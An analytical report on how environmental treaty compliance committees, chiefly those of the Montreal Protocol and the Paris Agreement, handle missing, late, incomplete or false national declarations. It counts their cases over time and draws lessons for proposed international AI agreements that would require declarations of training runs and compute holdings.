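# Reporting failures before environmental compliance committees, and what they imply for AI declarations

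## What compliance committees do and what counts as a reporting failure

The members of a treaty set up a compliance committee to consider whether each of them has met its obligations, and to recommend or decide what happens when one has not. Many environmental treaties have one. The members, called parties, are states and in many cases also the European Union. Most of what a committee knows about a party comes from the party itself. A government adds up the chemicals its factories made, the waste that crossed its borders or the greenhouse gases its economy released, and sends the figures to the treaty's secretariat, the permanent office that handles its daily business. A declaration is information that a party must supply about its own activity.

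Much of the committees' work has concerned declarations that were missing, late or wrong, and less has concerned parties that exceeded a limit. That could mean that parties mostly keep to their limits, or only that committees can notice a missing declaration more easily than an exceeded limit.

### Why a committee and not a court

Environmental treaties usually contain a dispute settlement clause, which lets one state take another to negotiation, arbitration or a court. When Victor (1996) reviewed the record in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, no state had ever invoked such a clause in a multilateral environmental agreement, despite many breaches. The clauses work only if one state accuses another. If a country makes too much of an ozone-depleting gas, the damage is spread across all countries, so no single government has much reason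 to risk the diplomatic consequences of a public accusation. Powerful states can sometimes put pressure on an offender by themselves, but weaker states cannot, and Victor adds that many observers think such pressure is inappropriate under a treaty that belongs to all its parties.

A standing committee meets on a schedule and reviews whatever the secretariat has noticed, so it doesn't have to wait for an accusation. The Montreal Protocol's committee, the first of its kind in a major environmental treaty, had plenty of work in the roughly five years before anyone lodged a formal submission with it. A standing committee can also hear a party that reports its own difficulties, which no court procedure encourages.

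Treaties call this style of work "facilitative". A facilitative committee treats a breach as a problem to solve with the party that committed it. The fullest definition is in the rules for the Paris Agreement's committee, which the parties adopted and the UNFCCC (2018), the secretariat of the UN climate convention, then published. The committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It may not act as an enforcement or dispute settlement body, or impose penalties or sanctions. It may talk with the party about what went wrong, help it approach the bodies that provide money and training, and recommend an action plan. In some cases it may also issue a finding of fact, which is the closest it comes to a reprimand.

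The argument for this approach is good when a breach is caused by a lack of staff or money, since a penalty supplies neither, but weaker when a government could comply and prefers not to. Governments also had self-interested reasons for choosing gentle procedures. Victor found that in the Montreal negotiations, Norway led a group that wanted a tougher procedure, while countries that doubted their own ability to comply helped to weaken the result. The United States first proposed an elaborate procedure but became less keen on a strong one, partly because it did not want a committee to find it in breach over its payments to the treaty's fund.

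### Four treaties and their committees

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and, since an amendment agreed in 2016, of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7*, the treaty's reporting clause, each party must report its annual production, imports and exports of every controlled substance within nine months of the year's end. It must also report figures for its baseline, the past level of activity that determines its limit, and may use best estimates for these where real data do not exist. Ten parties, elected for two years, sit on the Implementation Committee as governments, not as individual experts. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) lists three ways to open a case: a complaint by another party, an admission by the party itself, or a referral by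 the secretariat after its own enquiries have failed. The committee seeks an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations, but the Meeting of the Parties, where every party has a seat, decides. Because the committee's members are governments, their election is political. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) reported that the committee lacked a full membership in 2026 and could not meet until an extraordinary meeting in July settled which Eastern European state would join it.

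The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries over two periods, 2008 to 2012 and 2013 to 2020. Those countries had to report their emissions every year, and expert review teams of outside specialists examined the reports before any committee saw them. The Compliance Committee has twenty elected members in two branches, a facilitative branch and an enforcement branch. A problem formally referred to the committee is called a "question of implementation", and only a party or an expert review team can raise one, according to the UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol compliance procedure with respect to Liechtenstein*. The enforcement branch makes the final decision itself and announces it publicly. It cannot fine anyone, but a country in breach can lose access to the Protocol's carbon market. A party can appeal to the full meeting of parties only if the decision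 concerns its emissions target and the appeal is on the ground that the branch denied it due process.

The Basel Convention of 1989 governs shipments of hazardous and certain other wastes between countries. It sets no limit on tonnage, but an exporting country must obtain the importing country's consent before the waste moves. The nearest thing to exceeding a limit is therefore a shipment without consent, which the Convention treats as illegal traffic. According to the Basel Convention's *National Reporting*, each party must answer a standard questionnaire about the previous calendar year before the current one ends. The compliance committee has fifteen members, elected by the parties. A party can bring its own difficulties to the committee, or those of another party with which it is directly involved, and the secretariat can refer reporting problems. The committee may, on its own authority,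 advise a party. The Conference of the Parties, the full meeting of the treaty's members, sets the committee's work programme and has also authorised it to take stronger measures towards countries that persistently fail to comply.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party chooses its own climate target and must put forward a new one every five years. A party has no legal duty to reach its target, but it must submit a transparency report on its emissions and progress every two years. The least developed countries and small island states may submit this report at their discretion. The agreement's compliance committee has twelve members, who serve as experts: two from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the least developed countries and one from the small island states. A party may refer itself to the committee but cannot open a case against another party. The committee must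 open a case itself when a party has not submitted certain required documents, but under the rules published by the UNFCCC it may not examine the content of the documents in such cases. It can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a report only if the party consents. The committee itself decides what measures to take and reports to the parties once a year.

These rules shape what each committee does. The Paris committee opened 208 cases in 2025 (UNFCCC, *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee*, 2026), all concerning documents that parties had not submitted. Few other cases were possible, because the treaty gives the committee no emissions limit to enforce and no power to open a case over a poor report on its own initiative. A committee's caseload, meaning the matters it has taken up, therefore depends partly on how parties behave and partly on which failures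 can trigger a case.

### Five ways for a report to fail

A reporting failure is a required declaration that is missing, late, incomplete or wrong, whatever the reason. In March 2026, many small island and least developed states had sent no transparency report under the Paris Agreement. The UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) records that the committee did not count them as failing, because they were not required to send one. Among the 119 other parties, the committee counted 15 with something outstanding.

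Take an invented country, Verania, and a single refrigerant under rules like those of the Montreal Protocol. Verania's baseline is 200 tonnes and its limit for 2025 is half of that, 100 tonnes of consumption. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. (It also weights each chemical by its potency, which makes no difference with only one.) In 2025 Verania really made 40 tonnes, imported 75 and exported 10:

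40 + 75 − 10 = 105 tonnes

Its report is due on 30 September 2026.

Suppose first that the deadline passes and Verania has not sent the secretariat a report by the time the committee meets. Anyone can confirm this from the deadline and the list of parties, but nobody can tell from the missing report alone whether the ministry has lost its only statistician or would rather not show its figures. Innocent explanations do occur, and not only in poor countries. Victor describes how Italy struggled with its own bureaucracy to produce its data in the early 1990s, and how the European Community had trouble compiling consumption figures because of trade among its members and the need to protect business secrets.

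Now suppose the report arrives late, in February 2027, but every number in it is right. Verania has broken the deadline, but the committee can still learn everything it needed to know, some months late. Whether a report counts as late or missing can depend on the day someone checks. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/9*, which the Montreal parties adopted in 2019, notes that every party that owed data had by then supplied it, and that 169 of them had sent their 2018 figures by the 30 September deadline. A count on 1 October would have found some reports missing, but by the time of the decision there were none. But Victor warned that because annual data came in slowly, several years might pass after a phase-out date before anyone could fully assess whether the parties had met it.

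An incomplete report is harder to classify. Verania files on time and gives its production and exports, but leaves the box for imports empty. The committee can work out that consumption was 30 tonnes plus imports, so Verania exceeded its 100-tonne limit if it imported more than 70 tonnes, but the committee cannot tell whether it did. If someone reads the blank as zero, Verania appears to have used only 30 tonnes and stayed well within its limit.

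In the mistaken version, the form is complete and arrives on time, but a clerk has swapped two digits and entered imports of 57 tonnes. This puts consumption at 87 tonnes, well within the limit. The Basel secretariat checks incoming reports "to the extent possible" and sends queries. In the years Victor studied, the Montreal secretariat checked whether new figures seemed reasonable and wrote to the party if they did not. Such checks can miss a plausible wrong number like this one.

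Last, the report may be deliberately false. An official in Verania knows that imports were 75 tonnes and enters 57. The form is identical to the one the careless clerk sent. The two cases differ in what somebody in the ministry knew, which the form does not record. Outside evidence may show that some figures are wrong without showing whose they are or why they are wrong. According to the Ozone Secretariat's summary of their November 2026 meeting, the Montreal parties were still discussing a gap between the emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, that countries had reported and the levels that scientists observed in the atmosphere. They asked for more scientific analysis.

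### Reporting failures and overruns

An overrun is production, consumption, emissions or some other regulated activity above the permitted limit. In every version of the story, Verania overran by five tonnes. The overrun happened in factories and ports during 2025. The ministry's paperwork in 2026 could not change that, but it did affect whether the committee could see the overrun. Of the five faulty reports, only the late one reveals it, and only after a delay.

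The committee finds an overrun by subtracting the limit from the actual figure, which it can't do if no report comes. The limit may also be in doubt, because it too comes from a declaration. Had Verania put its baseline at 220 tonnes instead of 200, its limit would have been 110, and it would have appeared compliant after honestly reporting 105 tonnes. The Montreal parties therefore require any request to change a baseline to go through the Implementation Committee, with a justification, before they approve it. Errors can also make a party look worse than it is. If Verania had imported 57 tonnes and the clerk had typed 75, the committee would have recorded an overrun that never happened.

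This creates an awkward incentive, because a committee is most likely to detect an overrun when the party responsible reports accurately and on time. A government that reports nothing faces questions about its silence, which may be mild under a facilitative procedure, but for the moment it avoids questions about its consumption.

A short list of overruns is weak evidence by itself. If nearly all the reports are in and somebody has tested them against other sources, a short list probably means there were few overruns. If a third of the reports are missing, the list covers only the parties that filed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing on the HFC limits, states that almost all parties have met their first targets. That is a real achievement if the figures are sound, but the parties supplied the figures themselves. A missing report doesn't prove a hidden overrun either,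 since a late report may show that a country was well within its limit.

Some proposed international agreements on AI would put a compliance body in much the same position as environmental compliance committees. States or developers would have to declare their training runs (the computations that produce or further train an AI model) and their compute holdings (the AI chips they own or control). The body would start with forms filled in by those it was supposed to check, and some forms would be missing. If a developer declared no training run, it might have carried out none or one above the agreed limit, and the body could not tell which from the missing declaration alone.

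## Counting the cases: the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee

By the mid-1990s, most people who studied the Montreal Protocol said that its Implementation Committee dealt mainly with reporting, but they based this on impressions. Testing the claim requires choosing a unit to count, which matters to classify as "reporting" and which years to cover, and each choice can change the answer.

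### Victor's line count

Victor made the first attempt, using the reports of the committee's first twelve meetings, held between December 1990 and December 1995. He set aside procedural matters such as the election of officers and sorted the rest by hand into four categories, according to whether a passage was about the reporting and availability of data and whether it was general or concerned a particular country. He then counted the lines in each category, raising the count for the seventh meeting by a quarter because its report was in smaller type.

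The number of lines in a report only roughly measures a committee's attention, because the drafter can compress an hour of argument into a sentence. Victor also did all the coding himself, although he offered the marked-up reports for inspection. The totals below are summed from the figures for each meeting in his appendix.

| Meetings | Data, general | Data, one country | Other, general | Other, one country | Share about data |
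|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (December 1990 to August 1993) | 520 | 81 | 82 | 10 | 87% |
| 7–9 (November 1993 to October 1994) | 640 | 248 | 10 | 174 | 83% |
| 10–12 (1995) | 161 | 184 | 49 | 676 | 32% |

Data took up 84 per cent of the lines over the first nine meetings, so the usual impression was right for those years. In 1995 the share fell to less than a third. The committee had also begun to talk more about particular countries, which took up 13 per cent of the lines in the first six meetings and 60 per cent in the later ones.

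Victor's "data" category covers more than missing reports. At the eighth meeting, in July 1994, the committee debated at length which countries should count as developing and what to do when a country wanted to change figures it had already sent. General discussion of data at that meeting fills 461 lines, almost a third of all the data lines in the first nine meetings. Even if none of those 461 lines is counted as reporting, the data share for the nine meetings is still 58 per cent.

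A better reason for caution is that there were few limits to break in those years. For countries without the special terms given to developing ones, the ban on new supplies of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, began in 1994, and the ban on the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, began in 1996. Developing countries had a further ten years for the main phase-outs. The duty to report, however, applied from the start. In April 1992 the committee noted that no party's figures showed a breach of the limits, and that many parties had not sent complete figures on time. The committee would therefore have dealt mostly with reporting in those years, whether or not governments later kept to the limits.

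The change began in late 1993. The reports of the first six meetings contain only ten lines about a particular country's problems with anything other than data, and those of the next three contain 174. Most of the later jump came from one episode in 1995, when Russia told the other parties that it, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine would be unable to stop using CFCs and several other chemicals on time. The committee treated this as five submissions by countries about themselves, and these account for 600 of the 1,070 lines in the 1995 reports. Without them, data would again take up as much as 73 per cent of the lines.

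The figures these five governments had sent showed them within their limits at the time, although some observers doubted Russia's. The governments were warning that they would fail to comply from January 1996. Victor's "other" category therefore shows that the committee was turning to the control of chemicals, but not how many parties had exceeded a limit.

The two kinds of cases also reached the committee by different routes. The secretariat could see from its own files who had not reported, and it put nearly all the data cases on the agenda. The governments concerned brought nearly all the cases about limits. Nobody brought cases about false or mistaken figures. The committee had the power to check whether data were true but had not used it, and the secretariat's reviews for the committee covered only missing data.

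Some failures stayed off the committee's agenda for political reasons. By late 1995 governments owed US$119 million to the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs under the treaty. That was 22 per cent of the agreed contributions, and Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half of it. Governments disagreed about whether the contributions were legally binding, and none wanted to press for a decision. The committee therefore never discussed the unpaid contributions, and a count of its cases leaves them out.

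### One meeting in 2025

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes a list of the committee's recommendations, each labelled with at least one subject. The test can therefore be carried forward thirty years by counting recommendations instead of lines.

At its 75th meeting, in 2025, the committee made 17 recommendations:

- One was about annual data. It named four parties that had not reported for 2024: Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe.
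- Eight were about requests to change a baseline, mostly for HFCs.
- One was about licensing systems, the permit schemes that parties must run for imports and exports of controlled chemicals.
- Seven were about limits, or about a party's plan to return to its limits.

On a narrow reading, then, reporting accounted for one recommendation in 17, and limits for seven. Six of those seven concerned overruns that the countries' own figures showed. One of the six was Israel, which had reported its own breach. The seventh concerned Libya's progress with an agreed plan. (The committee closed one of the six cases, Zambia's, in July 2026 after the country corrected its figures.)

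The narrow reading leaves out wrong declarations, which are reporting failures too. A government that asks to change its baseline is saying that a figure it declared earlier was wrong. The committee accepted six of the eight requests and asked for more evidence on the other two. The licensing recommendation also concerned missing information, because three parties had not notified the secretariat that their licensing systems existed, as the treaty requires. If the eight baseline recommendations and the licensing one are included, ten of the 17 recommendations were about declarations.

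Both figures are correct, but the ten does not mean that ten governments refused to report. The first figure measures how often governments fail to send their annual report. The second is more useful for deciding what staff a compliance body needs, because checking a request to change old figures means going through licences, customs papers and invoices.

### The same count in other years

The labels make it possible to repeat the count for other years. A recommendation counts as a reporting case if at least one of its labels begins "Article 7 data reporting". This rule excludes recommendations that concern only licensing, corrections to data or changes to baselines. It includes the few unnumbered conclusions that the secretariat lists alongside the formal recommendations.

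| Year | Recommendations | Reporting cases | Share | Largest other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 99 | 23 | 23% | Limits and plans to return to them |
| 2014 | 18 | 9 | 50% | Limits and plans to return to them |
| 2015 | 17 | 4 | 24% | Limits and plans to return to them |
| 2016 | 16 | 5 | 31% | Limits and plans to return to them |
| 2023 | 9 | 6 | 67% | Licensing systems |
| 2024 | 23 | 5 | 22% | Baseline changes |
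| 2025 | 32 | 4 | 13% | Baseline changes |

The share of cases that concern reporting varies widely from year to year, partly because some of the totals are small. It was two-thirds in 2023 and an eighth in 2025, so a single year's figure can mislead. A few countries can also account for most of a year's reporting cases. Four of the six in 2023 concerned North Korea and Kazakhstan, and six of the nine in 2014 involved Israel or South Sudan.

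The treaty's schedule of limits explains more of these shifts than any change in how conscientious governments were. In 2005 developing countries had to halve their CFC consumption from the baseline, and they already faced limits on other chemicals. Roughly 57 of that year's 99 recommendations dealt with limits or with plans to return to them. The surge in baseline changes in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from HFCs. Many developing countries' HFC baselines rest on their consumption in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the first limits calculated from them applied in 2024. A wrong figure for 2021 had done no harm until then, but governments had a strong reason to recheck it once it affected their limits.

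The labels can also be misleading. More than a dozen of the 2005 recommendations about limits simply recorded that a country was within its limits or making progress with its plan. Of the 23 reporting cases that year, six noted that a country had caught up with its data. Another six asked countries for their 2004 figures by 30 September 2005, the normal deadline, so that the committee could check their plans. The other eleven were about outstanding data.

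The secretariat also labelled similar requests inconsistently over the years. In 2015 the committee asked Kazakhstan for its latest annual data so that it could check the country's plan, and the secretariat filed this under "Request for information". It labelled a nearly identical request to Kazakhstan in 2023 "Article 7 data reporting obligation". Small differences between years in the table therefore mean little. But the gap between the early 1990s and either 2005 or 2025 is too large for labelling to explain.

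### Recommendations, parties and time

Recommendations are convenient to count, but they understate the number of missing reports. The committee usually writes a separate recommendation for each country that exceeds a limit, but it tends to group countries that fail to send their annual data into one. In 2013, a single recommendation covered 15 parties that had not reported for 2012, including Switzerland, Kuwait and Yemen.

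Counting parties instead of recommendations can reverse the result. At the 73rd meeting, in 2024, two recommendations concerned plans to return to limits and only one concerned annual data, but that one named eight parties and the other two named one each. At the 75th meeting, counting parties only narrows the gap. Four parties had not sent annual data, while seven came up in connection with limits or plans. Six had asked for new baselines and three owed information about licensing. Armenia is counted under both missing data and baselines.

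A count of parties has its own weakness because the names can change within days. The committee drafts its decision on missing data before the full meeting of the parties, and in 2024 it let the secretariat remove any country that reported in the meantime. A country listed for exceeding its limits is harder to remove than one listed for missing data.

Counting by meeting time gives a third answer. Nobody has repeated Victor's line count for recent meetings, but a small version is possible with the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), which covers its July meeting. The part that follows up earlier decisions on particular countries has 38 paragraphs. Four deal with the countries that had been late with their 2024 data, and three with Kazakhstan, whose 2025 data the committee needed to check the country's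 plan. The other 31 concern limits, and ten of those are about North Korea alone, with which the parties had suspended trade in one group of chemicals. Reporting accounted for two of the six recommendations in this part but less than a fifth of the text.

A missing report needs a reminder and a new date, but when a country has exceeded its limit, the committee has to hear why, read a plan and decide whether the plan is fast enough. One such case can take longer than a dozen missing reports, so a body that planned its staffing from the number of cases would have too few people for the difficult ones.

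On this evidence, the committee dealt mostly with reporting failures from 1990 to 1994. It also did so in 2023, though that year had very few recommendations, and 2014 was evenly split between reporting failures and other matters. In 1995, five countries' expected failure to meet the CFC deadline dominated the agenda, and in 2005 the main subject was limits. Reporting failures were the majority in 2024 and 2025 only if a request to correct a baseline counts as one. The counts therefore do not support the claim that the Montreal committee has always dealt mainly with missing reports.

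### How filing improved

Missing reports take up less of the committee's attention partly because there are far fewer of them. In April 1992, eight of the 28 developing countries that owed data for 1990 had sent everything required. Of the other parties, 24 had complied for that year and 12 had not.

Reporting did not improve quickly. In July 1994, according to Victor, a third of the parties had still not reported their data for 1992. In September 1995, about half had not reported for 1993, although they had had a few months longer to report. Most of the missing reports were from developing countries, but several industrialised countries were behind too.

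Those proportions make the gap in knowledge look larger than it was. At its tenth meeting, in 1995, the committee observed that reporting was very good relative to overall consumption. The countries that reported used most of the chemicals, and many of those that did not were small users. A body that wants to know how much of an activity its reports cover should therefore weight each missing report by the amount of activity it would have described. It will usually have to estimate that amount, because the figure would have come from the missing report.

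Thirty years later, nearly every party reports. The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee recorded that, by its July 2026 meeting, all parties had sent their annual data for every year through 2023. For 2024, 197 parties had reported, and only Armenia had not. In July 1994, a third of the reports were missing, and the two dates are closely comparable because each fell about eighteen months after the end of the reporting year. By the 2026 meeting, 113 parties had also sent their figures for 2025, more than two months before the deadline.

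Victor's study can explain only the start of this improvement. He gave most of the credit to the Multilateral Fund, which paid for consultants to assemble developing countries' first figures and for training so that officials could continue the work. By 1995 every developing country with a long-standing programme of this kind had reported its baseline. The committee's questions and reminders also helped, as did a rule that a developing country could lose its funding if it did not supply baseline data. Mauritania responded quickly to that rule. Few countries stayed in default for long. In 1995, 15 parties were more than two years late with baseline data for the main CFCs and halons, and only three of them had been that late the year before.

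New obligations still lead to new reporting gaps. A country that ratifies the 2016 amendment on HFCs has six months to supply its baseline figures, and as of July 2026 six recent ratifiers, including Saudi Arabia and Nepal, had missed that deadline. All six had submitted their ordinary annual data up to 2023, but they lacked figures from past years for chemicals they may not have tracked at the time. A high filing rate under an established duty is therefore weak evidence of how parties will manage the first declaration under a new one.

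Forms have also become more complete. In 2014 the committee had to urge all parties to enter a number in every cell, even if it was zero. For 2024, eight parties sent forms with blank cells. The secretariat wrote to all eight, and each replied that the blanks meant zero.

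## Opening a case when a report is missing: the Paris Agreement

Cases about missing reports mostly reach the Montreal committee through its secretariat, but the Paris Agreement's committee must itself open a case when a document is missing, regardless of the party or its reasons. Most governments missed at least one of two deadlines that fell within six weeks of each other in the winter of 2024–25, and the committee opened all 208 of its cases for 2025 at a single meeting in April.

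### From a missed deadline to an open case

The parties set out the committee's powers in decision 20/CMA.1, which they adopted in 2018. Four failures oblige it to act:

- A party has not sent a new climate plan (formally a "nationally determined contribution"), or has no current plan in the public registry.
- A party has not sent all of its mandatory transparency reporting. For most parties this means an inventory of greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress towards the plan. Developed countries must also report the support they have given to others.
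- A party has not taken part in a session at which other governments question it about its progress.
- A developed country has not sent its two-yearly notice of the climate finance it expects to provide.

The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) describes how this worked in practice. Before each meeting, the secretariat gives the committee an up-to-date list of submissions received. The April 2025 meeting was the first since transparency reports fell due on 31 December 2024 and new climate plans on 10 February 2025. The committee first excused parties that had filed late but before the meeting ended: eleven with transparency reports, six with plans and three with finance notices. It then found that 171 parties had sent no new plan and that 37 had not sent all their transparency reporting. It decided to open a case for each of these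 parties (formally, to "initiate consideration of issues") and to notify them.

A party can reply with its reasons, a date for filing and a request for help. The committee proposed 22 September 2025 as the date for replies and was willing to discuss extending it, but reminded parties that it could not move the filing deadlines. A party can also ask for a consultation, a private conversation that officials from funding and training bodies can join. The case closes when the missing document arrives.

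Even this simple test needs some interpretation. The committee decided that a party is "maintaining" a plan if it has one in the registry whose time frame covers the date of the meeting. Members disagreed about whether a new plan must run to a later date than the previous one or could go further in some other way. They also disagreed about which countries must submit a finance notice. Some wanted to go by whether a country calls itself developed in its own report, and others by a list annexed to the UN climate convention. None of the 208 cases concerned a finance notice.

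For a time, the registry could also archive a plan that was still in force or label a plan active before it had started. A body that opens cases automatically therefore needs an agreed list of who owes which document and an accurate record of what has arrived.

### What the committee may not judge

Decision 20/CMA.1 bars the committee from considering the content of the documents in these cases, so it cannot ask whether a climate target is ambitious enough. It also cannot open a case because a party has missed its target, since that is not one of the four failures. A government that takes an extra year to write a serious plan therefore faces a case, while one that files an empty promise on time does not.

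The committee lets governments say whether a document is a climate plan. In 2025 some governments had sent documents to the registry that related to their plans but that they did not describe as plans. The committee recommended that the secretariat ask each of these governments what it had meant to submit.

If a transparency report has "significant and persistent inconsistencies" and the party consents to a case, the committee must rely on the recommendations of the outside experts who reviewed the report and any written comments from the party. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), the committee had 43 expert reviews before it by July 2026. Members were still discussing how to tell when an inconsistency is significant and persistent, and they had recorded no case of this kind. Persistence is hard to show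 this early because parties' second reports are not due until 31 December 2026.

Under the consent rule, a party that sends a badly flawed report can refuse a case, but a party that sends no report cannot. A government that wants to avoid the committee therefore does better to send a poor report than none. This incentive is probably weak under the Paris Agreement, because the committee cannot impose penalties. It would be stronger if a body that can impose them adopted the same rule.

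### Cases, parties and denominators

The table adds up the figures in the annual report and in the reports of the March and July 2026 meetings.

| | New climate plan | Transparency reporting | No current plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 2025 | 171 | 37 | 0 | 208 |
| Closed in 2025 | 41 | 9 | 0 | 50 |
| Opened in 2026, to 10 July | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Closed in 2026, to 10 July | 85 | 14 | 1 | 100 |
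| Still open on 10 July 2026 | 45 | 14 | 0 | 59 |

By July 2026, 149 of the 194 parties (77 per cent) had sent new climate plans, which every party must submit. (There were 195 parties until the United States left the Agreement in January 2026.) Only 119 parties must submit a transparency report, because reporting is optional for the 75 least developed countries and small island states. Of those 119, 105 (88 per cent) had met the mandatory transparency requirements. Dividing 105 by all 194 parties would give 54 per cent and wrongly suggest that governments were worse at reporting than at planning. Of the 75 states for which reporting is optional, 28 had sent a report.

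More plans arrived in the autumn. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft summary statement for that November's climate conference, gives a total of 167 by 18 November, which would leave 27 parties without one. Governments never adopted the draft, but *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) attributes this to a dispute over fossil fuels, which gives no reason to doubt the count. The draft also mentions 140 transparency reports, but it does not separate compulsory reports from voluntary ones, so the 140 cannot be used to update the figure of 105.

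The committee's annual report gives 171 parties without a plan and 37 with missing transparency reporting. It gives no combined total, and adding the figures to get 208 counts a party twice if it failed on both. *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026), by the think tank C2ES, mistakenly says that the committee found 208 "Parties" in breach in 2025, when the Agreement had only 195. The UNFCCC correctly referred to 208 "cases" in July 2026.

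Those cases involve between 171 and 195 parties. The number would be 171 if every party with missing transparency reporting also lacked a plan. It cannot exceed 195, so at least 13 parties must have had both problems.

### How far the rules explain the total

If the parties had written slightly different rules, the committee would have opened a different number of cases in April 2025, even if every government had behaved the same way.

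| Rule | Cases in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| The rule the committee applied | 208 |
| One case per party, whatever was missing | 171 to 195 |
| A case for every party that filed late, even if before the meeting ended | 228 |
| A separate case for each missing part of a transparency report | 236 |
| Transparency reports compulsory for all parties | 269 |

The fourth row uses the committee's breakdown of the 37 parties with missing transparency reporting. Thirty had sent no emissions inventory, 33 had not sent the information needed to track progress, and two developed countries had not reported on their support for others. These add up to 65 missing items, and at least 26 parties must have lacked both the inventory and the tracking information. For the last row, 61 of the 75 states with discretion over reporting had sent nothing by April 2025, and each would have added a case.

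The rules also explain why every case concerned a missing document. Missing an emissions target, even by a wide margin, does not open a case, so the caseload is not evidence that parties to the Paris Agreement fail mainly at reporting. But the rules do not explain why 171 governments failed to send a plan on time. If all of them had met the deadline, the same rules would have produced only 37 cases.

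The number of cases also depends on when documents are due. The UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) gives 11 February 2030 as the next deadline for new plans, unless the parties change it. Cases about plans will probably decrease until then, whatever governments do about their emissions. Cases about transparency reports could rise again in 2027, after the second reports are due.

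The sessions at which governments question each other could produce another wave of cases. Every party must take part in one, but by July 2026 only 49 had done so. Another 37 were due to attend in November, which would leave 108. Each session takes only some of the parties, so many of the 108 may be waiting their turn. If the committee opened a case against each of them, most of the cases might reflect the timetable more than the governments' conduct. The committee has opened no such cases so far, and in 2025 it invited the secretariat to consider what further information the committee would need before opening any.

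### The parties that did not answer

Most governments replied to the committee or sent the missing document. A shrinking group did neither, and their cases show how much a committee can achieve by opening cases automatically.

The first letters went out after the April 2025 meeting. At its July meeting the committee considered replies from 23 parties about their plans and from six about their transparency reports. By the meeting that ended on 2 October, another 63 had replied about plans and seven about reports. They mentioned shortages of money and data, slow approval procedures and, in some cases, armed conflict. More than 45 parties had sent no information, and the committee decided to follow up with them.

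By March 2026 the committee had sent several reminders, and 28 parties had still neither filed the missing document nor replied. It had received only three replies between October and March, so most of the others had presumably just filed. The committee decided to write to each of the 28, asking for information before the July meeting or for a consultation, and reminding them that it "shall take appropriate measures". Members disagreed about whether to name the parties that had still neither filed nor replied by July, and they postponed the decision.

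Replies then increased. Between the March and July meetings, 16 parties wrote about their plans and three about their transparency reports. The individual letters may have worked better than general reminders. So may the prospect of being named, which governments could read about in the March report after the secretariat published it at the end of April. But the head of the UN climate secretariat also sent all parties a message about their obligations on 1 June, so the increase can't be attributed to the letters alone.

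In July, twelve parties still had a document outstanding and had never answered. The committee invited them to a consultation at its September meeting to find out what was preventing them from filing. Members again disagreed about naming the twelve. They agreed to discuss in September whether to name them in the annual report, depending on how they responded. By then, 17 months would have passed since the committee opened the cases. The UNFCCC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) for the meeting of 1 to 4 September lists the consultations, a discussion of possible measures and the draft annual report. It is unclear whether the committee went on to name any of the parties.

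Naming parties would mainly reveal which governments refuse to answer the committee's letters. Climate plans are in a public registry, so anyone can already see which parties have not submitted one. Outsiders cannot see which of those governments have explained themselves, because the committee discusses the replies in closed session. Revealing who has refused to reply may still be useful, since even a government that has lost its statisticians can usually write to explain that.

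### Weighing automatic opening

The best argument for opening cases automatically is that nobody has to accuse anyone. Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, calculated that the parties without a plan on the day of the deadline produced 83 per cent of global emissions. Under a procedure that relied on complaints, some government would have had to complain about the world's largest economies. The Paris committee wrote to all of them on the same terms as the other parties that had missed the deadline. Its members also didn't have to argue about whom to pursue. They did have a choice about naming parties, and disagreed about it at two consecutive meetings, so they might well have disagreed about opening cases too.

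Automatic opening is also quick. The committee opened its cases less than two months after the deadline for plans. It did not have to investigate first, because a party can hardly dispute that a document is missing from a public registry.

A drawback is that a case carries little stigma when nearly every party has one. In April 2025, 88 per cent of parties were in default on their plans, and a government could reasonably treat the committee's letter as routine. When so many parties miss a deadline, the deadline or the help available may also be partly at fault. Decision 20/CMA.1 lets the committee raise such "systemic" issues with the full meeting of the parties, but by July 2026 the committee was still working out how to identify them. C2ES reports that members had suggested looking for parties that miss two plans in a row, or for regions where many parties report similar problems.

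Every reply needs an answer, which also adds to the committee's work, and its budget is so small that it held its consultations online. Only four parties had a consultation in October 2025, and three of them still had a document outstanding the following July.

It is hard to tell how many plans were filed because of the cases. C2ES credits the committee with helping to bring in 106 plans, although the committee's own reports add up to 126 by July 2026. Of those, 75 arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, when the UN climate conference in Brazil gave governments a separate reason to publish. Many would have filed late even without a letter. The committee's effect is easier to see in the replies from parties that had ignored it for a year.

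The most serious drawback is that the committee learns so little. When a case opens, it learns that a date has passed, and when the case closes, it learns that a document has arrived, but it doesn't learn what the party emitted or whether the figures are right. A designer can reduce the paperwork by allowing a short grace period, as the Paris committee did, and by sending a standard first letter to everyone. But to learn about conduct, a compliance body needs people to read the reports, and the power to act on what they find without first asking the party's permission.

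## Judging late and incomplete reports: the Basel Convention

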